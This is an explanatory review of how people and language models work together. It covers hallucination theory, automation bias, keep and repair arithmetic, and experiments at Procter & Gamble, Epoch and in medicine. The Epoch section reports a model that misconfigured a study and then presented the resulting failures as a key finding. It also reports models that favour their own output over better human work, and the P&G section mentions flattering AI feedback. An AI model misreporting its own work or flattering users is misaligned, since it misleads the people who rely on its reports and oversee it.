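# Human critical thinking combined with generative language models: the division of labour and how it fails

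## What the model does, what the person does, and how the pair is judged

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written request. People use them to draft reports, answer factual questions, write code and suggest diagnoses, and a person usually decides what to do with the text. The person's part is critical thinking, which means questioning the text, testing it and sometimes rejecting it. Researchers compare how well the person alone, the model alone and the two together perform, and try to explain why the pair sometimes does better than either alone but often does not.

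In an invented case, a bank analyst asks a model why a furniture chain went bankrupt. The model gives three causes: debt from a buyout, a late start in online sales, and the largest supplier's decision to stop deliveries. The first two are correct, but the supplier stopped deliveries a month after the chain filed for bankruptcy, so the third was a consequence of the bankruptcy. The analyst already knew about the debt and had suspected the trouble with online sales. After seeing both confirmed, the analyst accepts the third cause because suppliers do abandon failing shops, shortens a sentence and pastes the account into a memo. The bank starts asking its other retail borrowers how far they depend on a single supplier. The paragraph about the supplier looked just like the others, and nobody opened the court filing that contained the date of the bankruptcy.

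### Why the errors come out fluent

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation until the answer ends. The output is fluent, but *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) points out that it routinely includes claims the input does not support. The problem persists when the model can draw on retrieved documents.

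The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers adjust the model until it gives high probability to the text in a very large corpus. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that this goal produces errors even if the corpus contains no false sentence. Their argument turns writing into a sorting task. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the corpus and half plausible errors picked at random, and sort them into valid and invalid. Any language model can do the sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, namely one divided by the number of plausible errors. Mistakes in sorting then put a floor under mistakes in writing:

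error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (valid statements ÷ plausible errors) − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the probability that the model places on statements above the threshold and the probability that real text places on them. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if δ were large, a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the fit. The middle term is small when there are many ways to be wrong. A person's birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones. That leaves the sorting error, which is large when no pattern separates true statements from false ones, as is the case for birthdays and the date of a supplier's last delivery, but not for spelling.

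The proof gives a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts of this kind. A model fresh from pretraining should have an error rate at least as high as the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, it should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because their training text repeats it. They are much more likely to get a date wrong if it comes from a single court filing. A false statement about a supplier pulling out is also a likely sentence for a model to write, because suppliers do pull out in many true accounts of failed retailers.

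Post-training, the second stage, should teach the model to abstain when it lacks the fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, compared with zero for abstaining, so guessing is always the better strategy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1−t) points for a mistake. At t = 0.9 a mistake loses nine points, so answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%. Human ratings can have a similar effect to the tests. Developers often train models on a stand-in for raters' preferences, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) warns that this can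 reward answers that sound plausible without being faithful.

Researchers call the resulting false statements hallucinations. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) follows a common division into factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable facts about the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the text or instructions the user supplied. For a person working with a model, the more useful category is the plausible error, a wrong statement that reads as if it were right, with no hedging or obvious absurdity to signal the mistake. For example, in May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each model gave a different title, university and year. All three titles were credible for a computer scientist, but every title and year was wrong.

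Researchers dispute whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and otherwise output "I don't know"; such a program would be of little use to the analyst.

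### How often current models err

The best models are now very accurate on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The questions came in families of four close variants, and a stricter score counted a family only if the model got all four variants right on each of four tries. The five averaged 86% on that score.

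If mistakes fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would be right sixteen times in a row only 61% of the time (0.97 to the sixteenth power). The second number is higher than that because mistakes cluster on particular questions. The top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on one try and 97.5% when it had to get the same question right four times, so nearly all its failures were on questions that it kept getting wrong. Asking the question again and checking for a different answer would catch few of these. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* likewise notes that consistent errors can escape methods that look for disagreement between responses.

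In some respects, the exam is harder for models than everyday use. The question writers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, the models had no tools, and 73% of the wrong answers were failures to see something correctly in an image. Two results are still relevant to the furniture chain. In 8% of wrong answers, a changed detail called for a different response, but the model solved the familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. The wrong answers also seldom included a warning. Kelly and colleagues found an expression of doubt or an alternative in 39% of failed cases for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. They did not label the correct answers, so we can't tell from these figures whether doubt is a useful signal of error. Confident errors were also common in *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), which tested 17 models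 on coding requests, some of them impossible to fulfil, and classed 66% of hallucinations as confident fabrications.

People also make mistakes on such questions: individual raters got 90.8% of the exam's original questions right, even after the researchers had removed every question that fewer than three of four raters could solve. People and models tended to struggle with different types of question, with a negative correlation (−0.64) between their accuracies across types. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy.

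### The person's share of the work

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* entry identifies careful thinking directed to a goal as the core that many competing definitions share. Accepting the first idea that comes to mind does not qualify, and neither does suspending judgment however strong the evidence becomes. The American philosopher John Dewey divided the process into five phases, in which a person thinks of a possible solution, turns the difficulty into a definite question, uses one suggestion after another to guide the search for facts, works out what each would imply, and tests it.

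A language model supplies a suggestion and reasons for it, which leaves the person mostly to ask the question at the start and test the answer at the end. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a survey of knowledge workers, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) found roughly this pattern, with effort moving towards verifying information, fitting the response into the work and overseeing the task.

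For the analyst, critical thinking would have involved several distinct jobs. One is framing the question. Asking why this chain failed when similar chains survived gives a better answer than asking why it failed. Another is noticing what is missing, which here was any date for the supplier's decision. The analyst could also have considered another explanation, that the supplier left because the chain was already bankrupt. The next job is verification, which means testing an answer against something other than itself, such as a source, a calculation, a test run or independent knowledge. The analyst could have done this by opening the court filing, but not by rereading the paragraph. Rereading is easy to mistake for verification because good prose feels like evidence. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) observes that fluent explanations make a model's output more credible to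 its users. Finally, if the filing had settled nothing, the analyst could have declined to answer and left the supplier out of the memo. This differs from Dewey's endless suspension of judgment because it comes after a search.

### Relying too much, too little, or without looking

Over-reliance is accepting the model's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, separates both from trust, which is an attitude, since a person can distrust a system and still follow it. The review also warns against using agreement with the AI as the measure. A person who accepts every answer from a model that is right on 95 questions out of 100 will score 95 without catching any of its errors. Agreement also does not distinguish people who followed the advice from people who would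 have given the same answer anyway, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes. Many experimenters therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, then count how often they switch. The result depends most on the keep rate, which is the share of the model's right answers that are still right after the person has dealt with them, and the repair rate, which is the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects.

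The term automation bias comes from aviation and is older than language models. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used it for errors people make when they rely on automated cues instead of looking for information themselves, and they studied it in pilots flying simulated scenarios. The errors are either omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automation failed to flag it, or commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong automated instruction without checking it or despite contrary signs.

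In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that shows how strong the effect can be. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map, half of them with a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka's team told the aided group that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. Of the six events that the aid did not announce, aided students missed 2.44 on average and unaided students missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, rating it at about 82% when it was 94%. The aided group still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses per hundred events against 83.7 for the unaided group, so the overall score hid the errors that the aid caused.

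Skitka then asked whether people see the contrary evidence and discount it, or never look. In three follow-up studies, students read about a conflict between a computer and ordinary gauges in an aircraft, a car and the control room of a nuclear plant, and could see both readings. They showed no general preference for the computer. That suggests the students in the simulator had mostly failed to look, though people may choose differently on paper than in a real control room. A current definition, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describes people as relying too much on automated output "while discounting contradictory information". That wording is a better fit for an analyst who reads the filing and ignores it than for one who never opens it. The distinction matters because showing people the evidence helps only if the problem is that they fail to look.

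### Two tests for a pair

A person and a model working together show augmentation if they do better than the person alone, and synergy if they also do better than the model alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) illustrates the difference with two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which people saw an AI prediction before deciding. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks.

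| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Pair against person | Pair against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

Both pairs show augmentation, but only the bird pair shows synergy. If a report on the hotel reviews left out the third column, readers would see a gain of 14 points but not that using the AI alone would have gained 18. Augmentation is still the right test where law, ethics or safety requires a person to decide, but where the person or the AI could do the job alone, synergy is the reason to use both.

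The newest pooled figures for generative AI show the same split. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 420 papers and found that human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but scored 0.35 below whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Results varied widely between experiments. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so most of this literature can be used to test for augmentation but not for synergy.

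Synergy requires some difference between the partners. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) identifies two sources of difference: one party has information that the other lacks, as when a radiologist has talked to the patient, or the two process the same information with different abilities. Researchers disagree about how to turn these differences into better answers. One view is that the model should propose and the person should check, because each can catch mistakes that the other makes. Another is that whichever party is stronger at the task should decide, because a weaker partner with the final say changes right answers to wrong ones. A third, more pessimistic view is that people given fluent answers will stop judging for themselves, which Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. Some researchers hold that the way the work is arranged, such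 as who answers first and who handles which part, determines which of these outcomes a pair gets.

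## The case for pairing: the model proposes and the person checks

Pairing can work even if the person is less accurate than the model, as long as the person catches enough of the model's mistakes without changing too many of its right answers to wrong ones. Four things make this plausible. Checking an answer often takes less effort than producing one. People and models tend to make mistakes on different items. The person has information about the situation that the model lacks. The person can also often pick the best of several drafts without being able to write any of them.

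### How much the person has to catch

Suppose a model answers a set of questions and a person reviews every answer. A final answer can be right in two ways: the model was right and the person left it right, or the model was wrong and the person corrected it. Adding the two gives

pair accuracy = (model accuracy × keep rate) + (model error rate × repair rate)

Suppose a person working alone gets 70% of the questions right, a model gets 80% right, and the person keeps 95% of the model's right answers. Out of 100 questions, the model gets 80 right, and the person keeps 76 of those and wrongly changes the other four. The final score then depends on how many of the model's 20 wrong answers the person corrects.

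| Repair rate | Right answers kept | Wrong answers repaired | Pair accuracy | Compared with the model alone (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76 | 0 | 76% | worse |
| 15% | 76 | 3 | 79% | worse |
| 20% | 76 | 4 | 80% | equal |
| 50% | 76 | 10 | 86% | better |

The break-even repair rate is 20%, because the person has to repair four of the 20 wrong answers to make up for the four that the review spoiled. In every row of the table, the pair does better than the person alone, even when the person repairs nothing. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that many published gains came from studies of this kind, in which the AI was more accurate than the person and always following it would have helped. Augmentation, meaning a gain over the person alone, is therefore weak evidence that the person checked the AI's answers.

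For other accuracies, the break-even point is

break-even repair rate = (1 − keep rate) × (model accuracy ÷ model error rate)

The last fraction grows quickly as the model improves, from 4 for a model that is right 80% of the time to 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. A reviewer who still spoils one right answer in 20 would have to repair 95% of the better model's mistakes to match that model's accuracy. A reviewer who spoils only one in 100 would need to repair 19%. So a person can help an accurate model, but only by leaving most of its answers alone and changing one when there is good evidence against it, such as a conflicting date in a court filing. Changing answers because of a vague feeling that something is off will usually spoil more of them than it repairs.

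The formula holds by definition for any pair on questions with a right answer, and it counts every mistake as equally serious. The case for pairing depends on the claim that repair rates can be high. In the pooled experiments, pairs did worse on average than the better partner alone, which suggests that repair rates often aren't high.

### Checking can cost less than producing

Most people would have to try one divisor after another to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they could confirm the answer 83 × 97 in under a minute. Much professional work is also, to some degree, quicker to check than to produce. Writing a program takes longer than running it on a few cases with known results, and finding a relevant court ruling takes longer than opening it to see whether it supports the argument.

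Pairing can save a lot of time even when the model is often wrong. Suppose an answer takes an hour to write and 15 minutes to check, and the person writes a new answer whenever the model's answer fails the check. If the model is right 80% of the time, the person spends 15 minutes checking every answer and another hour writing a new one for one question in five, an average of 27 minutes per question. Pairing saves time as long as the check takes less than the writing time multiplied by the model's accuracy, which here is 48 minutes. The person can spend some of the saved time on a more thorough check, which should raise the repair rate.

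This arithmetic holds only if the check catches every error and there is something to check against. The analyst in the furniture case could have found the date of the bankruptcy in minutes. But no document settles whether the buyout debt did more damage than the late start in online sales, and testing that claim properly might take as long as writing the analysis. Checking takes little effort when a claim has an outside test, but many other claims take far more. The person also may not know which sentence to test, since a plausible error looks like a correct statement.

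### People and models go wrong on different items

A person who relies only on existing knowledge can correct a model's mistake only if they already know the answer, so the overlap between their mistakes and the model's limits how many they can correct. In the earlier example, the person scores 70% and the model 80%, but those scores alone don't determine how well the pair could do. If their mistakes are unrelated, the person knows the answer to 70% of the questions the model gets wrong, which is 14 of the 20 it misses in every 100. The pair could then reach 94% if the person always knew whose answer was right. If the person fails on every question the model fails on, the pair can score at most 80%, and the person's review can only lower that score. If they never fail on the same question, the pair could reach 100%.

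Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured this overlap for images in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022). They had people and several image-classifying neural networks label 4,800 pictures, many blurred by added noise. People gave each picture one label and rated their confidence as low, medium or high, while the networks gave a probability for every label. The researchers then used a statistical model to combine the judgements in pairs (two people, two networks, or one of each) and estimate the correlation between the two parties' confidence in the labels.

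That correlation was about 0.7 for two people, between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks, and only about 0.4 for a person and a network. At least five of six people got some pictures wrong that at most one of five networks did, and the reverse was true of other pictures. Mixed pairs were generally more accurate than pairs of people or pairs of networks, especially on the noisiest images. Steyvers and colleagues define complementarity as a mixed pair beating both two people and two networks. Synergy compares the pair with one person alone and one model alone, so the test for complementarity is usually harder to pass.

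The advantage disappeared in some comparisons where one partner was weak. A person paired with AlexNet, a network with low accuracy, did not always do better than two people. The mathematics of the model partly explains this, because different mistakes are most useful between partners of roughly similar skill. Skill here means the ability to tell the right label from the others. A lower correlation helps a mixed pair only while the weaker partner's skill, as a fraction of the stronger partner's, is larger than the correlation. Lowering the correlation from 0.4, for example, does not help if the weaker partner has less than two fifths of the stronger partner's skill.

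These were image classifiers that predate current language models. The newer exam by Kelly and colleagues gives similar evidence, since people and models tended to struggle with different types of question, but that difference does not show how often both fail on the same question.

### Why a statistical combination differs from reading the answer first

In the image experiment, a formula combined the person's label with the network's, treating the two as separate evidence. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) presents a simpler version of the method. A table records how often the person has given each label when the true answer was a cat, a bear and so on. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, then combines that record with the network's probabilities. On two collections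 of images, the combination was consistently more accurate than the person or the network alone, and ten images with known answers were enough to set it up.

Suppose a network gives a blurred picture a 60% chance of being a bear and a 40% chance of being a cat. A person who labels both animals correctly 90% of the time says it is a cat. The score for a cat is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and the score for a bear is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the chance of a cat rises to 0.36 out of 0.42, or 86%. Given the two track records, the person is justified in overturning the network's answer.

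Now suppose the person sees the network's answer first and says bear because the network did. The same calculation would raise the chance of a bear from 60% to 93%, but the real chance is still 60% because the person only copied the answer. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) points out that this method assumes the person's prediction is independent of the network's, which is false here. Steyvers and colleagues relax that assumption by estimating the correlation between the two, but they also combine judgements by formula, with weights learned from cases where the right answer is known.

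Someone reading a chatbot's reply has neither safeguard. The reply may influence readers before they have formed their own view, and they have to guess how much to trust it, with few cues other than its fluency. The statistical method also can't be used for most office work, because it combines labels chosen from a fixed list and can't merge two memos. The image results therefore show how much a person and a model could gain by combining their judgements, but a person who reads the model's answer first may gain much less.

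### Knowledge that the model lacks

Some corrections require information the model never received. If the bank analyst had spoken to the furniture chain's finance director a week after the bankruptcy filing and remembered the director mentioning a delivery from the supplier, the claim that the supplier's withdrawal caused the bankruptcy would look wrong at once, without any search.

In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) base much of their account of good teams on this kind of knowledge. They argue that people contribute tacit knowledge and experience, which matter most in ambiguous or new situations, while AI systems retrieve and organise large amounts of material. They want people to vet the sources and put the material in context. Their paper is a framework drawn from earlier research, and they describe the evidence that such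 teams outperform people or AI alone as mixed and highly dependent on context.

The person's advantage is also smaller than it first appears, because the model could have used notes of the phone call if the analyst had pasted them into the request. The person still has knowledge that nobody wrote down or thought to supply. That can be a lot, because people often recognise that a fact is relevant only when they see an answer that conflicts with it. Gonzalez and colleagues add a reason for keeping the person that is unrelated to accuracy: an AI system can't bear responsibility for a decision, so someone who can should set its goals and sign off on the consequences.

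### Choosing among drafts

A model can write five versions of an advertisement in the time a person takes to write one opening line. Someone who could not have written any of them may still recognise the best. Choosing among versions is a different use of judgement from finding an error in a single answer, and its value is easy to calculate.

Let p be the chance that any one draft is good, and suppose that the drafts succeed or fail independently. The chance that all n drafts are bad is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so

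chance that at least one draft is good = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is 30%, the chance of getting at least one good draft is 30% with one draft, 83% with five and 99.9% with 20. But a good draft helps only if the person picks it. A fair judge might approve 80% of good drafts and 20% of bad ones, then pick one of the approved drafts at random (or any draft if none passes).

| Drafts | Perfect judge picks a good one | Fair judge picks a good one | Blind choice picks a good one |
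|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 58% | 30% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 63% | 30% |

Extra drafts don't help someone who chooses blindly, while the fair judge gains a lot from the first few and almost nothing after that. Out of 100 drafts, this judge approves 24 of the 30 good ones and 14 of the 70 bad ones, so 24 of the 38 approved drafts, or 63%, are good. Raising that proportion would take better judgement, since another thousand drafts would leave it unchanged.

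The assumption of independence is also optimistic. Strong models tend to repeat their mistakes, so five answers to a factual question may all contain the same one. Drafts of a slogan or a product idea vary more, so choosing among several is most useful for tasks like these.

### The Procter & Gamble experiment

Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (*The Cybernetic Teammate*, 2026) tested a form of this at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, between May and July 2024. They randomly assigned 791 professionals to work alone or in teams of two, with or without an AI tool. Each team had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side. Everyone spent a day on a real problem from their own business unit, such as developing an idea for a new product or package. The tool ran on GPT-4, and its users had an hour of training. Experts then scored the quality of the proposals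 from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them or how.

| Condition | Proposals | Average quality, compared with working alone without AI | Share in the top 10% of all proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 154 | – | 5.8% |
| Team, no AI | 115 | +0.24 standard deviations | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Team, with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Without AI, technical staff working alone tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but this difference disappeared with AI. Adding AI to a team raised average quality by 0.15 standard deviations, but the increase was not statistically significant. Only teams with AI were significantly more likely to produce a top proposal than people working alone without it.

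This is good evidence of augmentation in realistic work, on problems the participants knew well. The experiment can't establish synergy, because none of the proposals came from the AI alone. This gap matters because many participants took more than 75% of their final sentences from the AI's output. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that this need not mean passive copying, because people may have steered the AI through many rounds before accepting its text. But the scores don't show how much the steering added to what a single request would have produced.

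The stage-by-stage analysis is more informative about the division of labour. Each person or team wrote five ideas, chose one, and developed it into a full proposal. The quality of the chosen idea depends on the average quality of the five, how widely they vary, and how well people choose. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of five ideas is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and someone whose ratings correlate at 0.5 with true quality will choose an idea that is on average half that far above it.

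AI raised the average quality of the ideas. The gap between the best and worst ideas was about the same in every condition, so AI seems to have improved the whole set about equally. It did not improve selection, since teams without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for people and teams with AI. Choosing at random from the five ideas would succeed 20% of the time. The ideas chosen with AI were still better on average, because the overall improvement outweighed the poorer selection.

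Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI's flattering feedback may have made people too attached to an idea, or that people may have understood ideas less well when they had not worked them out themselves. The experiment did not test either explanation, and the analysis does not include a significance test for the difference between 50% and 37%. The top two ideas may also have been closer together in the AI groups, which would have made the choice harder, and the similar range does not rule this out. Still, nothing in the result suggests that AI helped people choose, and participants may not have used it for that step. The experiment supports having the model propose more strongly than it supports having the person check. It also fixed the number of ideas at five, so it did not measure any gain from the AI's ability to produce many more.

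### What current models still leave to people

GPT-4 is now an old model, so the case for pairing needs evidence that human judgement still adds something to the best current models. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested leading models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning studies. Each model had a workspace, a Google account, about as much context as a new employee gets, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

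In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the finished report could easily accept that conclusion. Someone who checked the records of the failed runs to see why they had no answer would have had a good chance of catching the mistake, without having to design the study.

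*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports Epoch's November results for newer models. None of the six models tested met the employee standard, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

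That last result is a reason for a person to choose among drafts, since a model that favours its own writing over something better may pick the wrong one when asked to compare its draft with a human's. Because the models relied on first attempts, a person could also help by asking for a second attempt and comparing the two. These findings show where a person could improve the work, but not how often they would succeed, because Epoch tested the models without human partners. Epoch also judged the work by its own standard, and its staff know better than most people what a good Epoch chart or research plan looks like.

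The person's share can also shrink quickly. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step in their daily work, and Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over more tasks as models meet the required standard.

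## The case for leaving the decision to the stronger party

The usual plan for AI in medicine is for the model to advise and a doctor to decide. But once a model is clearly better than the doctor at a task, the doctor's review can do harm, because it may introduce more errors than it corrects. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* In a passage quoted by Medical Economics, they predict that human oversight meant to catch the AI's mistakes will probably make its results worse.

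Their claim covers the thinking parts of medicine, such as diagnosis, choosing tests and prescribing, but not radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis for clinicians, notes that two of the four authors hold commercial positions in autonomous care. The essay's underlying rule gives each decision to whichever party is better at it, so people would keep the tasks on which they are stronger.

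### What 106 experiments found

The broadest evidence for the rule comes from the meta-analysis that supplied the hotel-review and bird examples. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, and they yielded 370 comparisons. Some experiments scored accuracy and others scored quality or error, so the researchers converted every result to a common unit, Hedges' g:

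g = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average, and a small correction adjusts for experiments with few participants. If the better party averages 70 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a g of −0.23 means the pair averages 67.7. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair would rank at about the 41st percentile of the better party's results.

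| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks only | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks only | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

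In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, while in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 comparisons involved creation tasks, too few to show that the gain on those tasks was real, but the difference between decision and creation tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks include a lot of routine filling-in that AI does well, which leaves the person free to supply the idea.

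The last two rows are the main evidence for this case. Pairs did worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger, but better than the person alone where the person was stronger. Those people must have been choosing well between their own answer and the AI's, because simply averaging the two would always have put the pair between them, below the better one. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI on it.

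The AI was equally accurate in the hotel and bird experiments, so comparing them shows how large that difference in judgement may be. Nobody reported how often people kept the AI's right answers, but if both groups kept 90% of them, they must have corrected 12% of its mistakes on hotel reviews and 90% on birds. At that rate, a group would have needed to correct 27% of the mistakes to match the AI working alone.

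These averages are a poor guide to any particular task, because the results varied far more than chance would explain. The experiments with a stronger AI also differed from the others in many ways, so the reversal is only a correlation. Most of the experiments used older kinds of AI, such as classifiers, and few used generative models. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues covers only generative AI. The loss against the better party was still −0.20 after they removed eight outliers from the 54 experiments. But the newer studies don't clearly repeat the gain of 0.46 where the person was stronger. Synergy in those cases means beating the person, and pairs beat people by a wide margin only where the AI was stronger.

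### How a better model leaves less to correct

The keep-and-repair formula shows why the argument gets stronger as models improve. Suppose a model answers 980 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a reviewer keeps 95% of those right answers. The reviewer makes 49 of them wrong and has only 20 wrong answers to repair. Even if the reviewer fixes all 20, the total is 951 right answers, 29 fewer than the model would have had alone.

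| Model accuracy | Pair accuracy with a 95% keep rate and perfect repair | Repair rate needed to match the model with a 95% keep rate | Keep rate needed by a reviewer who repairs half the mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96.0% | 20% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 95.5% | 45% | 94.4% |
| 95% | 95.3% | 95% | 97.4% |
| 98% | 95.1% | impossible | 99.0% |

The second column falls as the model improves because the reviewer has more right answers to spoil. The last column shows that the reviewer can avoid this by overruling the model much less often. A reviewer who corrects half the mistakes of a 98% accurate model will lower overall accuracy by changing more than about one right answer in a hundred.

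It is hard to judge by instinct when to overrule a model. Imagine a reviewer who senses something wrong in 90% of a model's wrong answers and in 5% of its right ones. If the model is 80% accurate, the reviewer will correctly suspect 18 out of 100 answers and wrongly suspect four, so a suspicion is right 82% of the time. If the model is 98% accurate, the same reviewer will correctly suspect about two answers and wrongly suspect about five, so a suspicion is right only 27% of the time, even though the reviewer is just as perceptive. With the better model, a suspicion is a good reason to open the court filing, but doesn't justify changing the answer before doing so.

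*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models mathematically when people fall short of an ideal decision-maker, who weighs all the evidence correctly and therefore never does worse than the person or the AI alone. Real people may count the same evidence twice when the AI's reasons overlap with their own, or give the AI the wrong weight. With these errors, the most accurate option can be the pair, the person alone or the AI alone, and making the AI more capable can make the pair less accurate. In a simulation, a rule that adjusted the person's trust recovered about 2.6 percentage points with a strong AI and almost nothing with a weak one.

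The repair rate may also fall as models improve, since the mistakes that remain are likely to be the difficult ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 questions about which the AI had low confidence, where a person's judgement should be most useful. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions the AI answered correctly, but by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a gain that could have been due to chance.

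### Doctors with a stronger model at hand

The medical trial that advocates of this view cite most prominently is now three years old. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. For each case, every doctor listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders who did not know which doctors could use GPT-4 scored the reasoning.

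Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues had refined their prompt for GPT-4, and they think better prompts might have helped the doctors too. Doctors may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial did not test either explanation. Goh and colleagues warn against using the result to justify diagnosis without a doctor, because doctors had already chosen and summarised the facts in each case.

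The outcome also depends on the task. A companion trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, asked 92 doctors what to do next for a patient, a kind of question that often has no single right answer. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports a gain of 6.5 percentage points with GPT-4, with each case taking about two minutes longer. Lifespan.io's *“Thinking” AI Outperforms Human Doctors on Real-Life Data* gives scores for five cases from an earlier study of such decisions: 34% for doctors with ordinary sources, 41% for doctors with GPT-4 and 42% for GPT-4 alone. A later model, o1-preview, scored 89% on its own. Those doctors did not use o1-preview, so the figures don't show how much of its advantage they would have kept.

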